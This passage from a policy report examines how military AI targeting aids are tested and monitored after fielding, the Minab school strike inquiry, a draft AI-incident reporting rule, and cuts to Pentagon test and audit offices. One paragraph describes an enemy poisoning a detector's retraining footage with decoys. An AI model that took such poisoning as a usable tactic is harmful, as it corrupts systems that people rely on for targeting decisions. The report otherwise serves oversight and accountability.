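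In 2019 the convention's members agreed, in a set of non-binding principles, that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying such weapons. A new instrument could turn that into specific duties, such as testing a weapon in the terrain where it will be used or repeating the legal review after a major software change. But even if the instrument were binding, each state could still test its weapons in secret, as it can under Article 36, unless it were also required to share the results.

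## Detecting performance loss after fielding

A weapons review or an accuracy test describes a system as it was at the time. The brigade's vehicle detector could pass every check in January and miss many more vehicles by May, even if nobody has changed it. To notice the decline, the brigade needs a steady supply of cases where someone knows the right answer, and those are hard to get in war.

### Why performance falls

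A trained model doesn't wear out. Most models don't learn by themselves in the field either, as the National Academies committee noted in 2023, so a detector will normally give the same answer to the same image for as long as the unit keeps that version. Its results get worse because something around it changes:

| Change | Possible effect on the vehicle detector |
|---|---|
| Terrain or season | The snow melts, and dark trucks no longer stand out from the ground |
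| Sensor | A new camera sharpens edges differently, so boulders look more like vehicles |
| Enemy behaviour | Crews hide trucks under netting and leave inflatable decoys in the open |
| Stale database | The software labels a building as a barracks years after the army left it |
| Model update | The new version finds more trucks but fewer tanks |
| User habits | Analysts stop checking alerts with high confidence scores |

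The brigade can easily anticipate some of these changes, such as the arrival of spring or the purchase of a camera. Sensors also fail in less obvious ways, through noise, gaps in the data or faulty equipment. Enemy deception is even harder to anticipate, because the enemy looks for whatever the detector handles worst and then does more of it.

A stale database or a change in analysts' habits can reduce performance even when the model works exactly as it did in the test. For example, analysts who zoomed in on every alert in January may, after thousands of correct ones, approve most alerts without checking them by April. More of the detector's errors then reach the commander, even though it makes no more than before, and a unit that monitors only the model will miss the change.

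### A monitoring loop

To make monitoring possible, the software should log each frame's time and place, the camera, the model version, the bounding boxes and their confidence scores, and what the analyst did with each alert. Video takes up too much space to keep in full, but the unit can save every frame that produced an alert and a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, nobody can later count the vehicles that the detector missed.

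Testers then compare the new footage with the footage from the test. They don't need ground truth for this, so they can do it every day. One simple measure is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether new loan applicants still resemble the people in the data behind a credit model. Testers sort the frames into groups, such as bright, medium and dark. If *p*ᵢ is a group's share of the test footage and *q*ᵢ is its share of this week's footage, the index is

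PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The population stability index is zero when each category's share is the same in both datasets. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed and a value above 0.25 means a lot has. Suppose 60% of the frames in the winter test were bright, 30% medium and 10% dark, and after the thaw the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The bright frames contribute 0.44, the medium ones nothing and the dark ones 0.64, for a total of 1.08.

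A high index is a reason to investigate, but the detector may still work well on dark ground. A low index can be more dangerous. If the enemy throws nets over forty trucks, the brightness of whole frames hardly changes, so the index stays near zero while the detector misses all forty. Testers can compare finer features than brightness, but comparing inputs cannot show whether the detector's answers are right.

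To detect performance loss after fielding, someone has to establish the ground truth for a sample of frames. The sample should be random and include frames without alerts, and the people who label it shouldn't see the detector's answers. Testers score the detector on the sample, track its error rate from day to day, and raise an alarm when the rate rises too much.

An official should decide beforehand what happens after an alarm, because people are tempted to dismiss one during a campaign. The quickest response is to restrict the detector, for example by requiring a second source for every alert. Rolling back to the previous version fixes a bad update, but new camouflage would probably fool the old version too. Retraining can help with camouflage once someone has collected and labelled enough footage of it.

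A retrained model then needs a regression test, which repeats the earlier tests. The National Academies committee warned that new operational data can lower performance if it is corrupted or an enemy has poisoned it. For example, an enemy who knows that the brigade retrains on recent footage could park decoys where hurried labellers will mark them as trucks. Testers should therefore run the regression test on footage they gathered themselves.

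### How long an alarm takes

If a detector is right 90% of the time and testers label ten of its results a day, they will see three or more errors about one day in fourteen by chance, even when its performance has not dropped. If an alarm went off at three errors a day, everyone would soon learn to ignore it.

A cumulative-sum test avoids this by adding up the evidence over time. Suppose the detector classified 90% of objects correctly in its operational test, and the brigade wants to know if that falls to 80%. The error rate would then rise from *p*₀ = 0.10 to *p*₁ = 0.20. Testers keep a running total, *S*, which starts at zero, and update it after each labelled outcome:

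S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x)

x = ln(p₁ / p₀) = +0.693 if the detector was wrong

x = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) = −0.118 if it was right

One wrong answer raises the total by about as much as six right answers lower it. At 90% accuracy there are nine right answers for each wrong one, so the total keeps sinking back to zero. At 80% there are only four, and the total grows by an average of 0.0444 per outcome. If the alarm sounds at 5, it takes about 5 / 0.0444, or 113 labelled outcomes on average, which is 11 days at ten labels a day. (The exact average is a little under 100, because this division ignores the rule that the total can't fall below zero.)

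A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms:

| Threshold | Labelled outcomes before a true alarm | Days at ten labels a day | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 | 7 | 2 months |
| 5 | 113 | 11 | 16 months |
| 7 | 158 | 16 | 10 years |

The test catches large losses much faster than small ones. If new camouflage cuts accuracy to 50%, the alarm set at 5 sounds after about 17 outcomes, or two days. Detecting a decline to 85% takes about a month.

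If the detector classifies 1,000 objects a day, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% produces 100 extra errors a day, or about 1,100 in the eleven days before the alarm. The alarm takes longer if the loss affects only one kind of terrain. If one label in ten comes from snow and accuracy falls to 80% only there, overall accuracy drops from 90% to 89%, a change too small for the test to detect quickly. A separate running total for snow would need about 113 days to reach the threshold, and the snow may have melted by then.

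More labels would shorten all these delays. At 50 a day, the brigade would detect the fall to 80% in just over two days.

### Why labels are scarce in war

On a test range, testers can walk up to an object to check whether it is a truck. In a war, much of the ground truth about targets has to come from damage assessment, in which analysts use imagery and other intelligence to judge what a strike hit. These assessments often come late, because drones and satellites are needed elsewhere and cloud can hide the site for days.

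Damage assessment is also partial, because it covers only the targets that the force attacked, not the alerts that analysts rejected or the vehicles nobody found. This can hide a decline in the detector's accuracy. Suppose accuracy has fallen to 80%, so 20 of every 100 alerts are wrong. Analysts reject ten of the wrong alerts, and the force strikes the other 90 objects. When analysts assess the damage, they find that 80 of the 90 were genuine targets, so the detector appears to be 89% accurate.

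Assessors may also have to rely on the same sensor that led to the original mistake. If a drone's camera couldn't distinguish a decoy from a missile launcher before the strike, its footage of the wreck may appear to show a destroyed launcher. Assessors then record the strike as a success, and developers may later train on that record.

The brigade can get some labels in other ways. Its own trucks carry trackers that report their positions, so whenever a drone flies over them, testers can check whether the detector found them. This provides labels every day with little extra work, but only for friendly vehicles that aren't trying to hide. To get labels for enemy vehicles, the brigade could reserve a few flights a week to check a random sample of alerts with a better camera. A commander will be reluctant to give up flights for this, but without such checks the brigade would learn that the detector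 is failing only from the consequences of its errors.

### Losses in the field

There is little public evidence of performance loss in use. Maven did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, and weather can matter as much as terrain. In the 2024 figures, Maven's accuracy was about 60% overall but below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. If a quarter of the images came from such conditions, Maven must have scored about 70% on the rest. A week of fog could then more than halve its accuracy without any change to the model, and a monthly average would largely hide the drop.

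Matviyuk, a drone developer in Ukraine, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the enemy camouflages them. This is one developer's estimate, with no comparison figure for the same software against vehicles in the open. But developers have little commercial reason to understate what automatic targeting can do, and camouflage is a plausible cause.

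Jamming can make an attack drone's mistakes harder to detect. An operator normally steers the drone by watching its video, and a jammer can break that radio link. Developers have responded with software that locks onto a target and flies the last stretch by itself. Jamming doesn't make this software worse at recognising a tank, but it removes the operator who might have noticed that the drone had locked onto the wrong thing. It also cuts off the video that would have shown what the drone hit, and any log on board is usually destroyed with the drone.

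Hit rates under jamming need careful reading because a unit that counts only the strikes it saw will leave out many of the flights where the link failed. For a fair comparison, the unit would have to launch the same type of drone with and without jamming and film every attack from a second aircraft, which few units at the front can spare.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base, and had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago.

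A US military investigation preliminarily found in March that American forces had carried out the attack, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In late June, President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us."

The public evidence points more clearly to old intelligence than to AI, which many people suspected because Central Command was using Maven and Claude to work through targets at great speed. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the discovery hadn't spread far enough between staffs and agencies. The people who developed the target didn't know about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, dates the analyst's note to 2019 and describes "systems that didn't talk to each other".

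Several human checks could have caught the mistake. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the compound was probably on a list the United States had built up over decades, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the attack. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had.

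The military also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when Hegseth cut the office.

In September a UN fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that the missile had missed a neighbouring military target. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), published on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly. The findings on aim and recklessness are both compatible with a stale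 database, because a missile can hit exactly the building in a target record that is years out of date, and failing to check such a record may itself be reckless. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

AI's role is less certain. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. The newspaper also reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Albergotti's sources blamed people, though they spoke less than three weeks after the strike. In August Kane and Chaudhry also thought the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

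AI could still have contributed without misidentifying anything. It might have ranked an old record highly, or summarised the file on the compound without the 2019 note. It might also have produced so many targets that reviewers had no time to question this one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports critics' claims that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors during the campaign, but rushed reviewers could make the same errors without AI. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented this error, since an internet search turned up the school. That is possible only if somebody had connected the software to such sources and set it to search them.

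Ordinary accuracy monitoring wouldn't have helped. The target database listed the school as military, so testers who scored Maven's output against it would have counted the school as a correct identification. Checking the age of each record would have been more useful. Software can easily flag every target that no one has compared with recent imagery for a year, but at 1,000 targets a day, someone must have time to deal with the flags.

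Investigators with the right records could settle most of the dispute:

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why was the building on the target list? | The record's full edit history, with the date of its last review |
| Did AI select it or move it up the list? | The inputs and outputs of Maven and Claude, with version numbers |
| Could the software have found the 2019 note? | A list of the databases connected to Maven that day |
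| Did anyone compare old and new images? | Requests for image comparison, and the results |
| How carefully did people check? | What each reviewer opened, and for how long |

They could also rerun the case on the same model with the same inputs, once with the analyst's note and once without it. If the model warns of a school only when it has the note, the fault lies mainly with the disconnected databases. If it recommends the building either way, the model is at fault too. The Pentagon has since moved Maven's work off Claude, so this would work only if someone kept the version in use in February.

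None of these records is public. By July investigators had finished much of their work, and Central Command was reviewing it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand from Congress for the findings on 13 July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the findings wouldn't come out before 3 November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). There was no sign of them by early December.

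The Pentagon has responded faster before. It accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

### A duty to report AI incidents

A unit that discovers a fault in its detector may have no routine way to warn other units that use the same one. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (draft subcommittee text, May 2026) would create one. It would require the Pentagon to set up a single programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operational use.

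The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does one of four things:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The last item includes near misses, which are usually far more common than disasters and provide many of the same lessons. A vulnerability is a weakness that could have such effects, even if nothing has happened yet.

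Suppose an analyst sees that the vehicle detector has started marking ambulances as armoured vehicles. Under the draft, the unit would have to report this promptly to a designated official, who would decide whether to respond locally, at programme level or across the department. The official could obtain the logs and model information, order a retest or restrict the detector's use. For the most serious category of problem, the Pentagon would need a written correction plan. The draft would protect the analyst, contractors and their subcontractors from retaliation for reports made in good faith. Congress would get an unclassified annual report from 2027 to 2031, possibly with a classified annex.

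These are good foundations, especially the access to logs and the protection for people who report. Contractors' staff often notice a fault first, and they have the most to lose by reporting it.

The draft is weaker on what happens after a report. Before a system with a department-wide problem continues in operational use, the official must validate that any planned fixes "have been implemented", but the text doesn't require evidence that they worked. Retesting is only one of several responses the official may choose. A developer could therefore retrain the detector on more pictures of ambulances and install the new version, and the official could let units keep using it without a test of whether the system still attacks or marks ambulances.

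The programme also depends on somebody noticing the problem. A slow fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would probably count as a material loss of performance, but the draft doesn't tell units to collect the labels that would reveal it. It also doesn't set a threshold for "materially" or a deadline for "prompt". In the Minab case, if Maven only passed on an old record, a programme office could argue that the AI system hadn't caused the harm and that no report was due. A better rule would require a report whenever AI had been used in a strike that killed civilians by mistake, and leave the investigation to determine whether the AI was a cause.

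The May text is not law. The full House had passed its version of the act by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), and the House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). In that bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), negotiators kept some of the subcommittee's proposals, such as regional test hubs, but changed a section on budget "certification" to one on budget "guidance". The reporting programme in the May draft may therefore have been dropped, or may have lost its access to logs or its protection for people who report.

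## Independent review by test offices and public auditors

If units have no duty to report AI failures, outsiders will learn of most of them only when a reviewer looks for them. Three public bodies could do this for US military AI: the Pentagon's operational test office, its inspector general, and GAO, which works for Congress. The value of their findings depends partly on how freely they can investigate and publish.

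### What makes a reviewer independent

Suppose a tester discovers that a vehicle detector fails in snow, two weeks before the programme manager has to report that units have received it. If the manager decides the tester's next job, the tester may be tempted to attribute the failure to "unusual conditions". Moving the tester to a separate office would remove that temptation, but the manager could still withhold the footage, field the detector anyway or keep the result secret.

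Independence therefore depends on who appoints and dismisses the reviewer, who controls the budget, whether the reviewer can get data without the programme's permission, whether a bad result can stop the programme, and whether the reviewer has to publish. US law treats the three bodies differently:

| | Operational test office | Inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President appoints the head with Senate consent, and can dismiss the head if Congress gets the reasons | President appoints the head with Senate consent, and can dismiss the head after 30 days' notice to Congress | President appoints the head with Senate consent for 15 years; only Congress can begin a removal |
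| Budget | Defense secretary requests it, Congress votes on it | The same, but the inspector general can tell Congress that the request is too small | Congress funds it as part of the legislative branch |
| Data | Legal right to any Pentagon records the director considers necessary | Legal right to records, but the secretary can block some sensitive audits | Legal right to records, with exceptions for some intelligence |
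| Power to stop a programme | Can hold up a major programme by refusing to approve its test plan | None | None |
| Publication | Must write an unclassified annual report | Publishes most unclassified reports | Publishes most unclassified reports |

GAO is the hardest of the three to pressure, but it can only make recommendations. The operational test office is closest to the tests and can delay a programme, but its director works for the secretary whose programmes the office assesses.

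The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Division inside the Chief Digital and AI Office. Officials told GAO that its job was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while streamlining policy barriers. The division can give good advice, but it isn't an independent reviewer because it belongs to the office that leads AI adoption.

### Why Congress created the operational test office

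Congress created the office (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed embarrassingly in tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5.

The military services still run the operational tests themselves. The office approves the test plans of major programmes, watches the tests, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works. A major programme can't go into full production until Congress has that report. The director can't cancel a weapon, and the secretary may buy one that did badly, but Congress will know about the result.

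These rules suit tanks better than AI models. The law defines a major programme mainly by its cost, and the vehicle detector might cost only a few million dollars. Full production also means little for software, because every unit can install a new version on the day the developers finish it. The office may add smaller programmes to its oversight list but doesn't have to, so whether it reviews a particular AI system depends largely on whether it has staff to spare.

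### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or that the law didn't require, and to cut its civilian staff. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of the best systems to troops, and he expected to save $300 million a year, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

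| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of these posts within a month and was back to about half the original number by January. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised posts, of which 106 were filled. The table may differ because it leaves out posts in directorates that the reorganisation closed, but this is a guess. Against 126 posts, the office was still down nearly two-thirds in January.

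Cyber and space have recovered most of the posts they lost, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office closed two directorates. One of them handled policy and emerging technologies and seems the natural place for expertise on testing AI.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 in each year from 2021 to 2024. GAO found that programmes left the list because they had finished testing, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because the office had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The staff cuts therefore do not explain the whole drop.

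The shorter list of programmes hasn't made up for the loss of staff, however. The office had about three programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts, nearly six in June 2025 and almost four in January 2026. This is a rough measure, since some of the posts are administrative, but it is consistent with what the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO. They said they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. One of the unfamiliar fields was electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

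The order also disrupted access to data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research contractor, keeps the office's test data, so when Hegseth ended contractor support within seven days, staff lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could read classified material. The director kept the legal right to see any record, but staff needed a working database and a secure room to read the records.

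### Arguments for and against the cuts

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The action officers worried most that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls, meaning faults that nobody had found or written down. A crew can often work around a fault it knows about, for example by not relying on the vehicle detector in snow.

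There is a reasonable case for a smaller office. The services already have test agencies, so a second layer of review duplicates some of their work. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. Nobody has publicly identified a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. The action officers are also not neutral, because they lost colleagues and had to take over their work.

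But the lack of a known failure is weak evidence, since the office that would document one has shrunk. The Pentagon has also done little to support its claim of duplication. Congress told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and by May 2026 it had missed that deadline. In August a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), asked which studies lay behind the $300 million estimate. It also asked whether the services or defence companies had helped to decide which programmes came off the list, which would have given them a say in whether their own work was reviewed.

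Hegseth explained his broader approach in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That can be a good trade if the main danger is wasted money. But if the Pentagon skips a test of whether a radar mistakes airliners for missiles, it increases operational risk as well.

For AI, weak oversight of fast purchasing routes may matter more than the list of large weapons under oversight. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services develop or field equipment quickly without many of the usual steps. Congress gave the test office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these efforts, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO didn't show that any had done so, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly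 require oversight of such programmes.

The office's leadership also became more dependent on the secretary. Hegseth's order replaced the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Quade knew the subject well, but he came from the Navy, whose weapons the office judges, and the secretary had chosen him as temporary head without a Senate vote. The order also abolished the positions of the senior deputies, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services. More junior staff now do that job alongside their own, and may find it harder to tell an admiral that a test was inadequate.

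Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. That could protect the budget, but the secretary still judges first how much is enough. Warren argues in her letter that the Pentagon isn't meeting the requirement.

### The office's reporting on AI

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, covers tests in the year to September 2025. In its introduction, Quade names autonomy and AI among the technologies that testers must keep pace with. He calls for investment in ranges that can imitate enemy systems using AI, and for better data so that testers can use AI in their own work. The introduction does not report how any AI system performed.

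The rest of the report consists mostly of entries on individual programmes, such as the F-35 fighter and the Javelin missile. Neither Maven nor any language model is among the ten department-wide programmes with their own entries. Maven's absence isn't surprising, because it wasn't yet a formal programme of record, but it means the most widely used military AI system developed largely outside the office's normal work.

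Quade considers it more important than ever, as AI spreads, to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and writes that surveys are often the only way to do so. But a survey that shows an operator is tired can't show that the operator has been accepting wrong alerts. Hawley found much the same weakness in the questionnaires used on Patriot crews.

Quade also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. This should save time and reveal faults while they are cheap to fix. Combining the tests is riskier for a trained model than for a truck, because developers could end up training the model on the test footage. The Pentagon's AI test manual guards against that, but Quade also plans to overhaul the test manuals. Testers could safely combine the schedules if they withheld some footage from developers.

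This information is now harder for the public to find. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal because of concern that other countries could use AI to find US weaknesses in the documents.

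The concern is plausible, since a language model can quickly combine scattered remarks about a radar's faults from 25 separate reports. But foreign intelligence services have had years to download those reports, so removing the links now mainly protects future ones. The removal didn't fully hide the old reports either, since POGO could still open the files on 17 August. The law requires a version of each annual report that is unclassified and free of restrictions on sharing. The removal appears to break federal law, according to POGO, which has put copies online.

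Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. They gave Hegseth until 26 August to answer. If future reports appear only on a restricted network, members of Congress will still get them, but researchers won't be able to use them to check claims about AI-enabled weapons.

### GAO's audit of responsible AI

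GAO examined the Pentagon's AI safeguards more directly in its October 2026 report, after a Senate committee asked it to review how the department carried out and oversaw its guidance on responsible AI. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

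Each of the ten answered questions about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) sets out the main answers:

| Question | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| Does your guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine had done so |
| Does it set up oversight activities, or begin to? | Seven had done so |
| Will you monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
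| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the department's responsible-AI tenets? | Four said none did |

The three who didn't know about monitoring are a worrying sign, because a programme has to plan for monitoring early. Developers can't easily recover logs the software wasn't designed to keep. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may have been at an early stage, but any with a system close to fielding had probably not looked hard enough.

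These answers don't show how common the problems are. GAO warned that its ten cases don't represent the whole department, whose count of 378 AI uses is probably too low. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would fit a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The organisations were also reporting on themselves, and an office that plans monitoring but has no money for labels could honestly have answered yes.

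Eisner reports that, according to officials, some of the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines. Some of the guidance is optional, so this is less damning than it sounds. The Responsible AI Toolkit, for example, offers project teams a voluntary way to track risks and good practice. Some services also had practical difficulties. The Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools weren't available on its classified systems, and the Air Force said that it couldn't learn enough about the data or algorithms in companies' proprietary models. Officers can't check training data for bias if the company won't share it.

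The Responsible AI Working Council, the Pentagon's permanent forum on the subject since 2021, held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in the Chief Digital and AI Office told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four organisations had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council now meets again, but it has no charter defining its purpose or how often it must meet, so meetings could lapse again if other work takes priority.

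Staffing is a more serious constraint. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest while the office was being restructured. Three people couldn't review 378 uses of AI in any depth, but the plan was always for the services to apply the guidance themselves, with tools and advice from the division.

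The department set itself 64 tasks in 2022 to put responsible AI into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The count doesn't show how much the unfinished tasks matter. Appointing a responsible-AI lead in each organisation, which was among the first tasks completed, counts the same as a much harder technical project would.

A change in who oversees the Chief Digital and AI Office may matter more than any of these numbers. Until August 2025 the office reported to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the Barrier Removal Board. That board can waive many of the test rules that the responsible-AI staff might want to enforce.

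The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's recommendations on the council and the staff shortage. GAO didn't report a completion date, and without one the agreement commits the Pentagon to little. In December 2023, GAO recommended that the Chief Digital and AI Office set a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and drew up a plan, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information, and the recommendation was still open.

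GAO found a similar lack of follow-up in a separate 2026 review of federal AI purchases. Pentagon officials told GAO that they weren't prepared to collect lessons from those purchases because no policy required it. As a result, a programme office that discovers too late that its contract gives it no rights to test data may never warn the next office.

### The inspector general's evaluation

The DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's governance and buying process was meant to cover the office's strategy, its policies, and the AI it bought and developed. The evaluators found that basic policy documents were missing. They then limited the evaluation to strategy and policy, and said they would consider examining the AI products later. There doesn't seem to be a public evaluation of those products yet.

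The evaluators found that a directive setting out the office's responsibilities had been due by 1 June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policy. The delay had caused confusion about what the office was responsible for. A plan to carry out the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy was also unfinished in June 2024.

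This kind of audit can get results. The office had approved the plan by the time the inspector general published the evaluation in November 2024, and GAO's 2026 report cites a directive on the office's role. The audit's contribution is less clear, since the office was already working on both documents. Starting with policy was defensible, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad product before anyone has settled who is responsible for what. But it left the products unexamined just before the Pentagon began to field them much faster.

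The inspector general's independence has since come into question. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials. The defense secretary can also legally block an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then tell Congress why. An audit of how an AI system chose targets during a war could easily need such access.

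### Auditing procedures and measuring performance

Both AI audits checked whether the Pentagon had the right offices, documents and plans, and whether it had followed them. Neither measured how often any model was right. If GAO had included the brigade's vehicle detector among its cases, the programme office could have been rated well for having an oversight board, a list of risks and a monitoring plan, even if the detector found only 40 of 100 vehicles in snow. An office with a much better detector but no paperwork would have been rated lower.

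Procedural audits are still worth doing because they are relatively cheap, can cover many systems, and catch omissions that make later measurement impossible, such as a missing log. GAO also did broadly what the Senate committee asked. But readers could mistake the finding that seven of ten will monitor their systems for evidence that seven of the ten systems work.

Auditors could learn more about how well systems perform, without their own test range, by asking each programme office for its system's latest error rate and the date, model version and footage behind it. They could also ask who labelled the footage and who ran the test. If an office hasn't measured the error rate, that would itself be a useful finding. GAO could put sensitive figures in a classified annex.

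It would have to publish much faster, though. The ten organisations answered GAO's survey between June and August 2025, and GAO published the report fourteen months after the survey closed. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the survey answers predate the GenAI.mil portal and Hegseth's AI strategy. A short questionnaire every few months would give Congress more current figures than a two-year audit.

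Someone would also have to check the figures. GAO's auditors can see whether a test report exists, but judging whether 299 trials were really independent, or whether labellers had seen the model's answers, requires specialists. The operational test office has these specialists and a legal right to the data. It could retest one detector in ten on footage the developers had never seen, if it had enough staff and someone added the detectors to its oversight list.

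## Regimes in other countries and proposals for new ones

GAO could check whether ten American offices had followed guidance, but some of it was voluntary and the rest was scattered across directives, manuals and strategies. Britain has put its main rules for military AI into a single directive. NATO, the European Union and India have mostly issued principles and advice. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to create new assessment bodies, but the Pentagon has been slow to do so.

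### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers most AI that the ministry develops or buys for a particular need, from object detectors for surveillance to language models for personnel work. It exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk.

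Staff have to follow any rule worded as "must", but the ministry's cover note says the directive is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that can't meet a requirement yet should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is a realistic way to start, but it makes compliance hard to judge from outside, since a team with test results and a team with only a plan may both be following the rules.

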